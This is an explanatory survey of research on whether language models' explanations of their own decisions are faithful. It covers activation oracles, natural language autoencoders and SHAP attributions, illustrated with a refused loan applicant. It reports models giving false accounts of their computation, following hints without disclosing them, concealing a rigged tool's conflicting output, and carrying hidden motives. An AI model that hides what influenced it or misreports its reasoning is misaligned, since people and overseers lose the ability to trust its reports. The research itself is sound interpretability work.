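Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. The two tasks were to decide whether a film review is positive or negative, and whether one sentence follows from another. Each model classified a text, edited it as little as possible so that its classification would change, and then classified the edited text.

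Larger models reversed their own classifications far more often. The smallest Llama model did so only 3% to 6% of the time on reviews, depending on the prompt, while the two largest models in the study did so 82% to 96% of the time across both tasks. On average, doubling a model's size added about 12 percentage points.

These success rates are less impressive than they look. In the sample prompts, a model receives a review that calls a film dull, predictable and unengaging, and rewrites it to call the film engaging, enjoyable and pleasantly surprising. Almost any classifier would change its label in response, so the model needed no information about itself. The edit also replaces every critical phrase at once, so it doesn't show which ones mattered. Kalyvas and colleagues measured how much of the original text remained, but not whether a smaller edit would have changed the label.

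They also had the model list the words that had caused its classification, then edit only those words. In most settings, this produced the smallest edits and the ones that best matched the words human annotators had marked as important. But it did not reliably make the edits more likely to reverse the model's answer, so the explanations looked more like human ones without being consistently more faithful.

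### How Claude added 36 and 59

The evidence so far compares explanations with behaviour. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic compared an explanation with the computation itself. They built a more readable approximation of Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose components each respond to a recognisable pattern, and traced which components affected which. One example was the sum 36 + 59, which the model answered without writing any working.

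1. One group of components handled the approximate size of the numbers. It combined something near 36 with something near 60 and arrived at roughly 92.
2. In parallel, another group handled only the last digits. It worked like a memorised table, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.
3. Later components combined the two results. Of the numbers that end in 5, the closest to 92 is 95.

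The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9 in the tens column. Schools teach this method, but it bears little resemblance to the computation the researchers had traced.

Lindsey and colleagues think the model learned to explain addition by imitating people's explanations, while training shaped its circuits for adding in whatever way produced correct answers. Because the model learned the two abilities differently, nothing required its explanation to match its circuits.

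Both methods give 95, so checking the answer could not have shown that the model's account was false. The difference would matter when the answer is wrong. Someone who forgets to carry the one will answer 85, but a system that attaches the right last digit to a bad estimate could just as easily answer 105, so a teacher who believed the model's account would look for the wrong mistake.

This is the clearest published case of a model describing a procedure that it did not use. But it covers only one kind of problem in a small model from 2024, and the readable approximation may have left out part of the computation. The model also had no chance to write out its steps before answering. If it had first written "6 + 9 = 15, carry 1", it could have used that text to calculate the total, and the schoolbook account might then have been true.

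### When stated reasons are least reliable

Self-explanations seem to fail most often when the real cause is one that people seldom give as a reason. A model's training text contains many explanations of addition that involve carrying the one, but hardly any that describe making a rough estimate while separately looking up the last digit in a table. It also contains few explanations that cite the position of the right answer in a list of examples. A refusal that really did depend on debt is much easier to explain correctly, because debt is the reason people usually give.

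A model is also more likely to leave an influence unmentioned if it can use it without writing out any working. In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All of them followed simple hints, often without acknowledging them, but when hints took calculation to decode, most models rarely followed them without saying so.

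How information reaches a model also affects whether the model says it used it. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 models evidence of a user's preferences, such as their political leanings. The evidence was either in the user's message or returned by a tool, such as a search of the user's email, and it was either a plain summary or raw material from which the model had to infer the preference. When the answer followed the preference, every model was more likely to have written that it was tailoring the answer if the evidence was a summary, and also if it was in the user's message. The difference between message and tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1 32B. A bank's assistant that retrieves the applicant's file with a tool would be in the condition where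 models disclosed the tailoring less often.

Training can widen the gap between what a model does and what it reports. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to, but not for concealing the hint. The models learned to follow the hints almost every time, but in most of the test settings they mentioned the hints in fewer than 2% of their chains of thought.

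Models' reports about their own condition are also sensitive to wording. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) gave GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 an impossible task, in which a program rejected everything they submitted. With each action, the models had to rate their distress from 1 to 7. One tool was described as relieving "processing strain", though using it changed nothing about the task. After using it, the models lowered their ratings by an average of 1.17 points, while a tool with a neutral description had a smaller effect. This bears only indirectly on the applicant's question, because ratings of distress are not reasons for a decision.

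Much less is known about how often explanations are wrong in everyday use, because in most experiments the researchers plant the influence on the model's answer. Karvonen and colleagues criticise such settings as narrow. They looked for hidden causes by editing prompts that mostly came from real conversations. In one case, a model had turned a light comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". When they changed this to "I love being accepted", the story stayed a comedy. Few people would have guessed that cause, but they were searching for surprising behaviour, so their results can't show how common such causes are in ordinary answers.

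There is the least evidence on the applicant's own question. AlMarri and colleagues tested small models that were poor at the task, and Plunkett and colleagues tested models from 2024. Neither study shows how accurately a current model would report the weight it had given to a debt ratio.

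## The view that answers should come from the model's activations

Claude 3.5 Haiku described schoolbook addition because it had learned from people how to explain addition, but had learned to add in some other way. One remedy is to teach a model to explain itself using facts about its own computation. Another is to ignore the model's explanation and translate its activations, the numbers it calculates on the way to an answer, into words. When the bank's language model refuses the applicant, whatever made it refuse has affected those numbers. An explanation based on them might mention the loan officer's note even if the model's own reply would not.

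Nobody can read a model's activations directly, so the methods in this section all rely on a language model that has learned to describe computations in words. Such a model can also write plausible sentences that are false.

### Teaching a model facts about itself

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025, revised 2026), Belinda Li and colleagues use existing interpretability tools to produce correct answers, then train a language model to give them. This answering model is usually a copy of the model being explained, with extra training, while the explained model stays fixed. The answering model learns to answer three kinds of question.

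1. What kind of text activates a given feature? A feature is a direction in the activations that tends to be active on one recognisable kind of text, such as city names. The correct answers come from Neuronpedia, a public library in which language models have described features from the texts that activate them.
2. What would the model output if some of its activations came from another run? The researchers run the model on "Paris is the capital of", copy in activations from "Rome is the capital of", and record whether the answer changes from France to Italy.
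3. What would the model output if part of its input were missing? The researchers run it with and without that part.

For the first kind of question, a program inserts the list of numbers that defines the feature into the question, where the numbers for a word would normally go. The answering model then receives something like "What does ___ mean at layer 12?"

Li and colleagues tested this on 1,550 features of Llama 3.1 8B that they had left out of training. GPT-4.1 mini compared each new description with the one in the library, and the trained model scored 76 out of 100. Copying the description of the most similar feature in the training data scored 59. Prompting Llama without this training scored 40, even when only the best of five attempts counted.

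Some of the remaining errors come from the library. A reviewer looked at 100 descriptions that had scored zero and classed about 27 as clear mistakes by the trained model. In about 43 cases, the library's description was poor. For example, the library described one feature as technical terms about computation, but the feature was active on phrases such as "rather than". The trained model had correctly called it a feature for comparisons and contrasts. Results also depend on the model being explained, and Gemma 2 9B scored only 43 on its own features.

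The next table compares a model trained to explain itself with another model that had the same training. The scores for the last two kinds of question are percentages of exactly correct answers.

| Question | Explained model | Trained on itself | Other model, same training | Itself, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What activates this feature? | Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2 | 70.3 | 40.1 |
| What if these activations were replaced? | Qwen3 8B | 64.0 | 54.1 | 5.0 |
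| What if these activations were replaced? | Llama 3.1 8B | 48.6 | 41.7 | 3.2 |
| What if this hint were removed? | Qwen3 8B | 83.4 | 58.1 | 8.9 |
| What if this hint were removed? | Llama 3.1 8B | 63.8 | 56.7 | 8.1 |

The models explained themselves best in every row, which agrees with the behavioural evidence for privileged access. But the advantage on features seems to come from having similar activations, which a different model can also have. Llama 3 8B, a closely related model, described the features of Llama 3.1 8B just as well (77.0). The much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored 63.9, or 74.1 after the researchers trained a conversion between the two models' activations.

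The activations also helped only a little with the second kind of question. When the researchers trained Qwen to predict the effect of replacing activations without showing it the activations, it got 59.9% right, compared with 64.0% when they showed them, because it could predict most of the answers from the text and the position of the change.

### Predicting the effect of removing an input

The third kind of question is the closest to the applicant's, because removing an input directly tests whether it affected the answer. Li and colleagues added a hint such as "The answer is B" to multiple-choice questions and asked the model how its answer would change without the hint. They counted a reply as correct only if the model correctly predicted both whether its answer would change and what it would be without the hint.

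Before training, Qwen predicted a change for only 8.6% of the questions, although removing the hint changed its answer on two thirds of them. Sceptics found the same failure in chains of thought. Training on about 12,600 examples raised its exact score from 8.9% to 83.4%.

This is an impressive improvement, but the model was given only the text of the question and the hint, and did not read its activations. To predict its answer without the hint, it mostly has to answer the question, and a model is naturally good at giving its own answers. The bank could also delete the loan officer's note and run the model again, which is much more reliable than a prediction that is wrong about one time in six. The predictions could be more useful for choosing which of many possible changes to test.

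The training also covered one kind of planted hint, always in the same place and in nearly the same words. Nobody has shown that a model trained this way could predict what it would do if the debt ratio were missing from an application.

### Rewarding a model for naming what changed its answer

The applicant will usually want an explanation in ordinary prose, and a model that can predict a hint's effect might still leave that effect out of its explanation. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) train models to make the explanations themselves more faithful.

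1. They insert something into a question. In their illustration, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and a model says that Jordan wants to be helpful. With the word "secretly" inserted, it might say that Jordan wants to take the credit.
2. They record whether the insertion changed the answer.
3. The model sees the altered question with its own answer to it, and writes an explanation.
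4. The explanation earns a reward of 1 if it mentions an insertion that changed the answer, or leaves out one that did not. Otherwise it earns 0.

Half of the examples contain an insertion that changes the answer, so a model that always mentions the insertion, or never does, gets only half of the possible reward. Cheah and colleagues measure success by the correlation between whether an insertion changes the answer and whether the explanation mentions it. A correlation of 0 means that the explanations give no information about which insertions changed the answer, and a correlation of 1 means that they mention exactly those insertions.

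Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B were trained separately on inserted single words and on inserted opinions such as "My teacher believes the answer is A".

| Insertion | Model | Before training | After training | New datasets, before | New datasets, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion | Llama | 0.04 | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Opinion | Qwen | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.69 |
| Single word | Llama | 0.05 | 0.54 | −0.07 | 0.07 |
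| Single word | Qwen | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

Training clearly helped the models disclose opinions, and Qwen did so equally well on datasets it had not trained on. This is encouraging for the loan officer's note, which is also an opinion. For single words, almost none of the improvement carried over to new datasets, and training on one kind of insertion did little to help the models disclose the other. An applicant's debt ratio resembles the single words more than the opinions, since it is part of the case and no fixed phrase introduces it.

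The reward is also easier to earn than it sounds, because a program only checks whether the explanation contains the inserted word. In one question, the nonsensical word "tutorially" changed Llama's answer about what Remy would do next. After training, Llama explained that Remy would give directions without worrying about whether they were "organized in a tutorially fashion". This explanation earned the full reward, although it didn't say that the word had changed the answer.

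The record of which insertions mattered came from the model before training, and Cheah and colleagues did not measure how much training changed its decisions. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect a change in how the model answers. The trained models also wrote shorter explanations, which lowers the risk of mentioning something irrelevant but gives the reader less information.

### Asking questions about activations

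An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations and a question about them, and answers in words. Adam Karvonen and others named the method in 2025. It builds on an earlier design called LatentQA. An activation oracle would let the bank ask about a particular refusal without relying on the lending model's own explanation. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) describes how the method works.

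1. The explained model processes a prompt, and a program saves its activations at one layer for the last ten tokens.
2. The oracle receives a separate prompt with ten placeholder tokens, followed by the question.
3. At an early layer of the oracle, the program adds the saved activations to the oracle's own activations at the placeholders.
4. The oracle writes its answer without ever seeing the original text.

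The third step uses this formula:

$$\tilde{r}_k = r_k + s\,\lVert r_k \rVert\,\frac{h_k}{\lVert h_k \rVert}$$

Here $h_k$ is the explained model's activation for the $k$-th saved token, $r_k$ is the oracle's own activation at the $k$-th placeholder, and $s$ is a strength setting, normally 1. Dividing $h_k$ by its length and multiplying by the length of $r_k$ keeps the added numbers in a range the oracle can handle.

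The oracle is usually a copy of the model it explains, with a small set of extra weights. It learns from about a million examples, which include questions about a model's instructions, yes-or-no questions, and tasks that involve predicting the words around the saved activations.

Researchers often test oracles by training a model to give hints about a secret word without ever writing it, then asking the oracle for the word. Torrielli and colleagues used 20 secret words and four oracles with 8 billion to 27 billion parameters. When the oracles answered freely, they named the right word 22% to 43% of the time. Random guessing among the 20 words would succeed 5% of the time, so the oracles were extracting some information about the word, but most of their answers were wrong.

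### Vague, invented and guessed answers

A wrong answer would do less harm if it came with low confidence. Torrielli and colleagues asked the oracles to rate their confidence from 0 to 100, and Gemma 2 9B wrote 100 almost every time. In pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the right answer had the higher stated confidence only 40% to 53% of the time, which is no better than chance.

Two other measures worked much better. The first is to ask the same question twenty times and count how often the most common answer appears. This count ranked a right answer above a wrong one 72% to 89% of the time. The second is to calculate the probability the oracle assigns to each of the 20 candidate words, instead of letting it write freely. This raised accuracy to between 53% and 65% and ranked right answers above wrong ones at least 92% of the time. When the oracles wrote freely, they often produced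 a generic word such as "secret" or "password", even when they could pick the right word from a list.

A loan application has a known list of inputs, so the bank could use the second method and score "debt ratio", "credit history" and "officer's note" as candidate answers. But the method always returns an item from the list, even if the real cause isn't on it. Finding a hidden word is also a different task from measuring how much an input affected the decision.

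Vagueness is another common fault. Torrielli and colleagues cite a test by Arya Jakkli and others in which about half of an oracle's free-text answers were too general to check. An oracle may also reconstruct the nearby text from the activations, then guess as any outsider would. Asked about the refusal, it might infer that the text concerned a loan and a high debt ratio, and reply that debt was the reason. Sceptics already suspect the lending model of making this plausible guess, and the oracle's version would seem more authoritative because it came from the model's activations.

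Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to fix these faults. Their most effective change was to have Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a model's chain of thought in two and write a training question about the second part that would be hard to answer from the text of the first part, but might be answerable from its activations. They also supplied activations from five neighbouring layers, used text that the model being explained had written, and added the activations at greater strength.

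On Bauer and colleagues' own benchmark, which subtracts what guessing would achieve, the oracle's score rose from 0.244 to 0.435, and its score for giving specific answers rose from 0.076 to 0.205. The oracle also invented less, but they say it still does so frequently. Repeated sampling also helps. On a secret-word task, keeping only the answers on which at least eight of ten attempts agreed raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%, but left about four fifths of the cases without an answer.

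They also found that some oracles could tell true cases from false ones better than their replies suggested. One oracle, asked whether a model was telling a user what the user wanted to hear, was right only half the time because it tended to answer "No" to everything. But it gave "Yes" a higher probability for a true case than for a false one 83% of the time. If an oracle says "No" when the bank asks whether the officer's note influenced the refusal, that answer may only reflect the same tendency to say "No".

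Some evidence suggests that oracles can do more than guess from the text. When Bauer and colleagues asked why Qwen3 8B was about to abandon a line of reasoning, an oracle given activations from the last 50 tokens scored higher than Qwen itself given the full text. The oracle still scored only 2.1 out of 5.

### Blind spots for particular concepts

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that an oracle reads a model less well if it has trained on that model's activations. They trained copies of Qwen3 8B to hide one of five words, such as "leaf" or "moon", then trained oracles on the activations of different copies.

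The results were clearest for models that gave hints and had been trained only on the game. An oracle trained on the original Qwen, which had no secret, named the hidden word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a model hiding a different word and 35% for those trained on a model hiding the same word. When a model hid both "leaf" and "moon", an oracle trained on a model hiding "leaf" gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one.

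A simple statistical classifier could still identify the missing word from the oracle's own activations, so the word had reached the oracle. Undoing the oracle's training in six of its middle layers also made the word much more probable in its answers. Bersia and Gaintseva conclude that training had changed what the oracle reported. The oracle probably learned to ignore the word because the word was present in all of its training activations but was hardly ever the right answer.

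The experiment covers one base model and five words, and the effect was smaller for models that refused to give hints. The result should still worry a bank, because debt comes up in nearly every loan application, so an oracle trained only on the lending model's activations might learn to leave debt out of its answers. Training the oracle on activations from the original model, before the bank adapted it to lending, could be safer, although nobody has tested this on loans.

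### Turning an activation into text and back

Oracles need training examples with known answers, and for most activations nobody knows the answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues avoid this requirement by using two models in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). A verbalizer turns an activation into a few short paragraphs, and a reconstructor estimates the activation from those paragraphs alone. If the estimate is close to the original, the paragraphs must have carried much of the activation's information.

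Both start as copies of the explained model, and training reduces the average squared distance between the original activation $h$ and the rebuilt one:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(V(h)) \rVert^2$$

$V$ is the verbalizer and $R$ is the reconstructor. The researchers report the share of the variation in activations that the rebuilt versions capture. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 is perfect. Their systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

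Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the pair a natural language autoencoder. It does not take questions, so someone who wants to know why a model gave an answer has to read the texts for the relevant tokens and look for a reason. The researchers see this as an advantage, because a question can suggest its own answer. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to a prompt in English. If someone had asked an oracle whether the model took the user for a Russian speaker, the oracle could have guessed yes. The autoencoder's texts mentioned Russian without a question to suggest it, well before the user mentioned vodka, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed the vodka to champagne. This led them to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language.

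In another case, Opus 4.6 had to use a calculator tool on a sum whose answer is 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The autoencoder's texts suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on that result. A separate method that traces the effects of individual features supported this. Here the activations were a better source for answering "Why did you say 491?" than the model's reply, which implied that the number came from the tool.

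Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, also reports a test on a Claude model that researchers had given a hidden motive. An automated investigator with an autoencoder identified the motive in only 12% to 15% of attempts, but with other interpretability tools and no access to the training data, it succeeded less than 3% of the time.

### How far to trust the text

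The texts often contain invented details. In a test on a poem about a rabbit, one text quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the prompt. Another text correctly said that a passage was about Korean historical records, but named a source that the passage did not mention. Readers can easily catch invented claims about the prompt by checking it, but invented claims about the model's reasoning would be much harder to catch.

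Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. They also found that claims were more often true when they described the general theme rather than specific details, and when they recurred over several neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim tended to harm the rebuilt activation more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true.

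The style of the texts is another reason for caution, because before the main training the verbalizer learned from summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which had read a passage and imagined what a language model would be thinking about at the end of it. The researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. They also tested whether the two models had developed a private code. Paraphrasing the texts or translating them into French made the rebuilt activations only slightly worse, which suggests that they had not.

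After further training to answer questions, the verbalizer showed the faults of other oracles. Rewording a question could move its scores by 10% in either direction. When asked about a model's response to a request about bypassing electronic locks, it confidently gave an irrelevant explanation about memorable brand names.

Even a perfectly accurate text about what the activations contain would not by itself answer the applicant's question. The activations will contain her debt ratio because the model has read her application, and they would probably contain it even if the ratio had no effect on the decision. The number of times the texts mention debt would not show how much weight it had either. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues similarly warn that if 20% of a model's transcripts show signs that it suspects a test, this doesn't mean that the model gives a 20% probability to being tested.

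To show that something in the activations affects the model's answer, a researcher has to change it. In one experiment, Opus 4.6 read instructions that offered a reward for even numbers, and a user then asked for an odd one. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers edited the autoencoder's text to say that even numbers brought a penalty, rebuilt activations from the original and edited texts, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. This is good evidence that the text had described a real cause, although the original behaviour was fragile and did not seem to recur in the public version of the model.

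The bank could try the same with the officer's note, but deleting the note would be simpler. Activations are more useful when the bank doesn't know what to delete. If the texts keep mentioning something unexpected, such as the applicant's street, the bank has a reason to change the street and run the model again.

### Who can use these methods

These methods apply only to neural networks. If the bank's original scorer consists of decision trees, it has no such activations to translate.

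These methods also require more access than asking a model questions and reading its replies. Oracles and autoencoders require the model's activations, and Li's and Cheah's training methods require permission to train the model or a copy of it. A bank has both if it runs an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. If it rents a closed model through a company's online service, it normally has neither and would depend on the company to run the analysis.

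The computation needed for training varies widely. Cheah and colleagues trained each of their models in about 60 hours on a single consumer graphics card, and Bersia and Gaintseva trained an oracle in about 18 hours on one data-centre chip. For Gemma 3 27B, the main training of an autoencoder took a day and a half on 16 faster chips. Once trained, the autoencoder writes about 500 tokens per activation, so describing every token becomes impractical beyond about ten thousand tokens. A single loan application would easily fall within that limit, but it would be impractical for a bank to check every token of every decision.

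Anthropic has released its training code, autoencoders trained for several open models, and a public demonstration on Neuronpedia. Outside researchers can use these to examine open models, but not Claude. The applicant cannot examine the model that rejected her application unless the bank tells her which one it is, and even then she could not examine an adapted version.

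## Whether feature attributions describe the model correctly

A scorer built from decision trees has no activations, so the bank has to explain it with an external method, usually SHAP. The argument for letting a program compute the answer assumes that the program's numbers describe the model correctly. The arithmetic behind a SHAP value is rarely in doubt, but its meaning is harder to establish, and an assistant can report an attribution of 0.30 correctly and still leave the applicant with a false belief about the scorer.

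### Attribution and the effect of a change

The applicant's debt ratio has an attribution of 0.30, but replacing it with the reference applicant's ratio lowers her estimated risk by 0.40, because the change also removes the ratio's joint effect with her short credit history.

For a model with two inputs, the gap has a simple form. Let $m$ be the effect of one input on its own, and let $I$ be the interaction, meaning the extra effect when both inputs differ from the reference:

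$$\text{attribution} = m + \tfrac{1}{2}I \qquad\qquad \text{effect of changing the input back} = m + I$$

For debt, $m$ and $I$ are both 0.20, so the two quantities are 0.30 and 0.40. They are equal only if the inputs do not interact, as in a linear model. The gap can be wider with more inputs. If an effect appears only when five inputs are all unfavourable, each input gets a fifth of the effect, although changing any one of them would remove all of it.

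An attribution can also be too high. Suppose a model adds 0.30 to the risk score of anyone with high debt, a short credit history, or both. For someone with both, SHAP attributes 0.15 to each, but changing only one would not lower the score.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows how this could affect the notice a refused applicant receives. It examines Nair and colleagues' procedure, which names the factors with the largest attributions. In the paper's example, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only in combination. A past delinquency raises them by 3 and recent credit inquiries by 2.5. The two interacting factors each get an attribution of 2, so a notice with room for two reasons names the delinquency and the inquiries. Yet correcting either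 interacting factor would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the lender had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, she would have no reason to check it based on the notice.

The bank could instead report the effect of each change, but these effects do not sum to the difference between the applicant's risk and the reference applicant's. In the loan example, they are 0.40 for debt and 0.30 for credit history, a total of 0.70, but the applicant's risk is only 0.50 higher. The total is too high because both effects include the full joint effect of debt and credit history. SHAP splits the joint effect between the two features to avoid counting it twice, so an attribution does not show what would happen if the applicant changed only one of them.

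### Changing the reference applicant

The four runs used to compute her attributions include two other combinations of inputs that the bank would accept, because their risk is below its limit of 0.50. The bank could have compared her with someone who had either combination.

| Accepted applicant used as the reference | That applicant's risk | Debt ratio's attribution | Credit history's attribution |
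|---|---|---|---|
| Low debt, long history | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| High debt, long history | 0.40 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Low debt, short history | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0 |

The scorer and her application are the same in every row. Debt gets zero in the second row because the two people have the same debt ratio, so it cannot account for any difference between their scores. If the bank averaged over all three references, as SHAP does with a group of applicants, debt would get 0.23 and credit history 0.17.

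*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of attribution methods, argues that attributions should depend on the reference, because changing the reference changes the question being answered. Sarpong and Commey object only when someone leaves the reference unstated or presents one set of attributions as the only correct one. They are right, but a bank could still choose a reference that makes debt look decisive or irrelevant, without saying anything false.

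Shanklin and colleagues favour a reference close to the approval threshold, because a refusal notice has to explain why the lender refused the applicant rather than accepting her. The official commentary on Regulation B gives a similar example, in which the lender compares an applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. Nair and colleagues allow such a reference, but their illustration uses a much stronger applicant, at the favourable 75th percentile on every input. In the table, the applicant with a risk of 0.40 is closest to the limit, and using that applicant as the reference would remove debt from the explanation.

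How important a cue appears also depends on whether the output is measured in log-odds or probabilities. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, studied language models that return probabilities for a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. When two cues each support the same answer, removing one might lower the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8 but the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943, so both cues look unimportant on the probability scale. Delaunay planted rules in the data to test which scale recovers them better. Log-odds did better when either of two cues was enough and the probabilities were close to 0 or 1, while probabilities did better when the rule needed both cues.

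### Inputs that move together

Real applicants' details are correlated, and this forces another choice. To calculate $v(S)$, the model's output when only the inputs in $S$ are present, a program can fill in the absent inputs in two ways:

$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr] \qquad\qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x_S$ is the applicant's values for the inputs in $S$, $X$ is a randomly chosen applicant, and $\bar S$ is the set of absent inputs. The interventional value on the left takes the absent inputs from any applicant, while the conditional value on the right takes them only from applicants who share her values for the inputs in $S$.

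Suppose a scorer uses only the debt ratio and gives a risk of 0.60 if it is high and 0.20 if it is low. Half of all applicants have a high ratio. The form also asks about monthly card payments. The scorer ignores them, but they are high for exactly the applicants whose debt ratio is high. For one of these applicants, interventional values assign 0.20 to the debt ratio and nothing to card payments. Conditional values assign 0.10 to each, because learning either fact first raises the expected risk from 0.40 to 0.60, and learning the other then adds nothing.

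The main argument for computed answers was that an input the scorer ignores gets an attribution of zero. This is true of interventional values but not of conditional ones. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model on health survey data, using age, income, blood pressure and waist size to predict death within five years. Conditional values also gave importance to body mass index, which the model did not use.

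A causal argument also favours interventional values. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) distinguishes a person's real characteristics from the numbers someone enters into the model. The applicant's card payments and debt ratio may be related in real life, but a bank employee can change one number on the form without changing the other, and interventional values describe what the model does then. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) concludes that nobody should use conditional values when inputs are correlated, because they treat correlation as causation.

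The drawback of interventional values is that they depend on the model's output for people who could not exist, such as someone with a high debt ratio and no payments to make. The training data included no such people, so the model's output for them may be arbitrary.

Chen and colleagues, who include both of SHAP's original authors, argue that interventional and conditional values suit different purposes. They trained a logistic regression on Lending Club data to predict default, ranked each applicant's inputs by attribution, and replaced up to ten of them with their averages, one at a time. The predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the interventional ranking, which was almost bound to happen because in a linear model an input's interventional attribution is exactly the effect of setting it to the average. In a second test, 40 of 1,000 genes determined a simulated response to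 a drug, and the researchers found more of the 40 using conditional values. Those values suit a biologist, who wants to know about the genes and cares little about the particular model. The refused applicant is asking about the model that refused her, so interventional values suit her better. A regulator might still want conditional values, because they can reveal that a model relies on substitutes for a characteristic it is not supposed to use.

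Correlated inputs also make rankings unstable when a bank retrains its model. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) write in *The Attribution Impossibility* that if a lender retrains a credit model on the same data with different random seeds, SHAP may rank income first about half the time and the debt ratio first the other half. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. Equally good models can rely on either of two correlated inputs, so a faithful ranking has to change from one model to the next. They propose averaging attributions over 25 or more models and reporting a tie where the inputs are interchangeable. The average is more stable, but it doesn't describe the particular model that refused an applicant.

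### When attribution methods disagree

SHAP is one of many attribution methods, and data scientists often use several. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who worked with such tools, and 21 had seen methods disagree about the same prediction. One interviewee had seen a bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan according to one method and towards approving it according to another.

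Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on several models. For a neural network that predicted defendants' risk scores from seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders for at least some defendants. Agreement was even lower for German credit applications, which had 20 inputs each. The researchers also showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations. In 86% of responses, the practitioners relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they had no way to decide. When SHAP was one of the two methods, they picked it about two thirds of the time.

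Much of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. Some use the gradient, which is how fast the output changes for a tiny change in an input, while SHAP accounts for the full change in output from a reference input. Sarpong and Commey give the example of $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$. As $x$ goes from 0 to 1, the output rises by 0.993, but the slope at $x = 1$ is only 0.034. At $x = 1$, a gradient method therefore rates the input as nearly irrelevant, while SHAP with a reference of 0 attributes the whole rise to it, and neither result is wrong. Sarpong and Commey conclude that a disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share the same reference and the same way of handling absent inputs.

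More seriously, someone can deliberately build a discriminatory model for which LIME and SHAP both produce innocuous explanations, as Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019).

### What the impossibility theorems prove

An applicant has a debt ratio of 45%, and the reference applicant's is 20%. Two scorers that use only this ratio both give a risk of 0.70 at 45% and 0.20 at 20%, so debt has an attribution of 0.50 in both. But between 43% and 45%, risk rises with the ratio in one scorer and falls in the other. If the applicant asks whether getting down to 43% would help, the answer is yes for the first scorer and no for the second, and she cannot tell from the attribution which one she is dealing with.

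 Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, turn this kind of example into a general result. It applies to methods with two properties, both of which SHAP has. A method is complete if the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the reference data. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input's attribution depends only on its own function. The theorem also needs two conditions:

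1. The input can vary continuously around the applicant's value, and the reference data include values outside the range she is asking about.
2. The possible models are varied enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of ordinary size usually meet this condition, but linear models do not.

Under these conditions, for any behaviour near her value and any attribution whatever, some possible model has both. Now suppose someone uses only the attribution to decide between two behaviours, such as "the risk rises here" and "the risk falls here". Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

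$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Specificity is the chance of recognising the first behaviour when it is true, and sensitivity is the chance of recognising the second when it is true, each measured on the model for which that chance is lowest. Tossing a coin scores 0.5 on both, which already reaches the limit.

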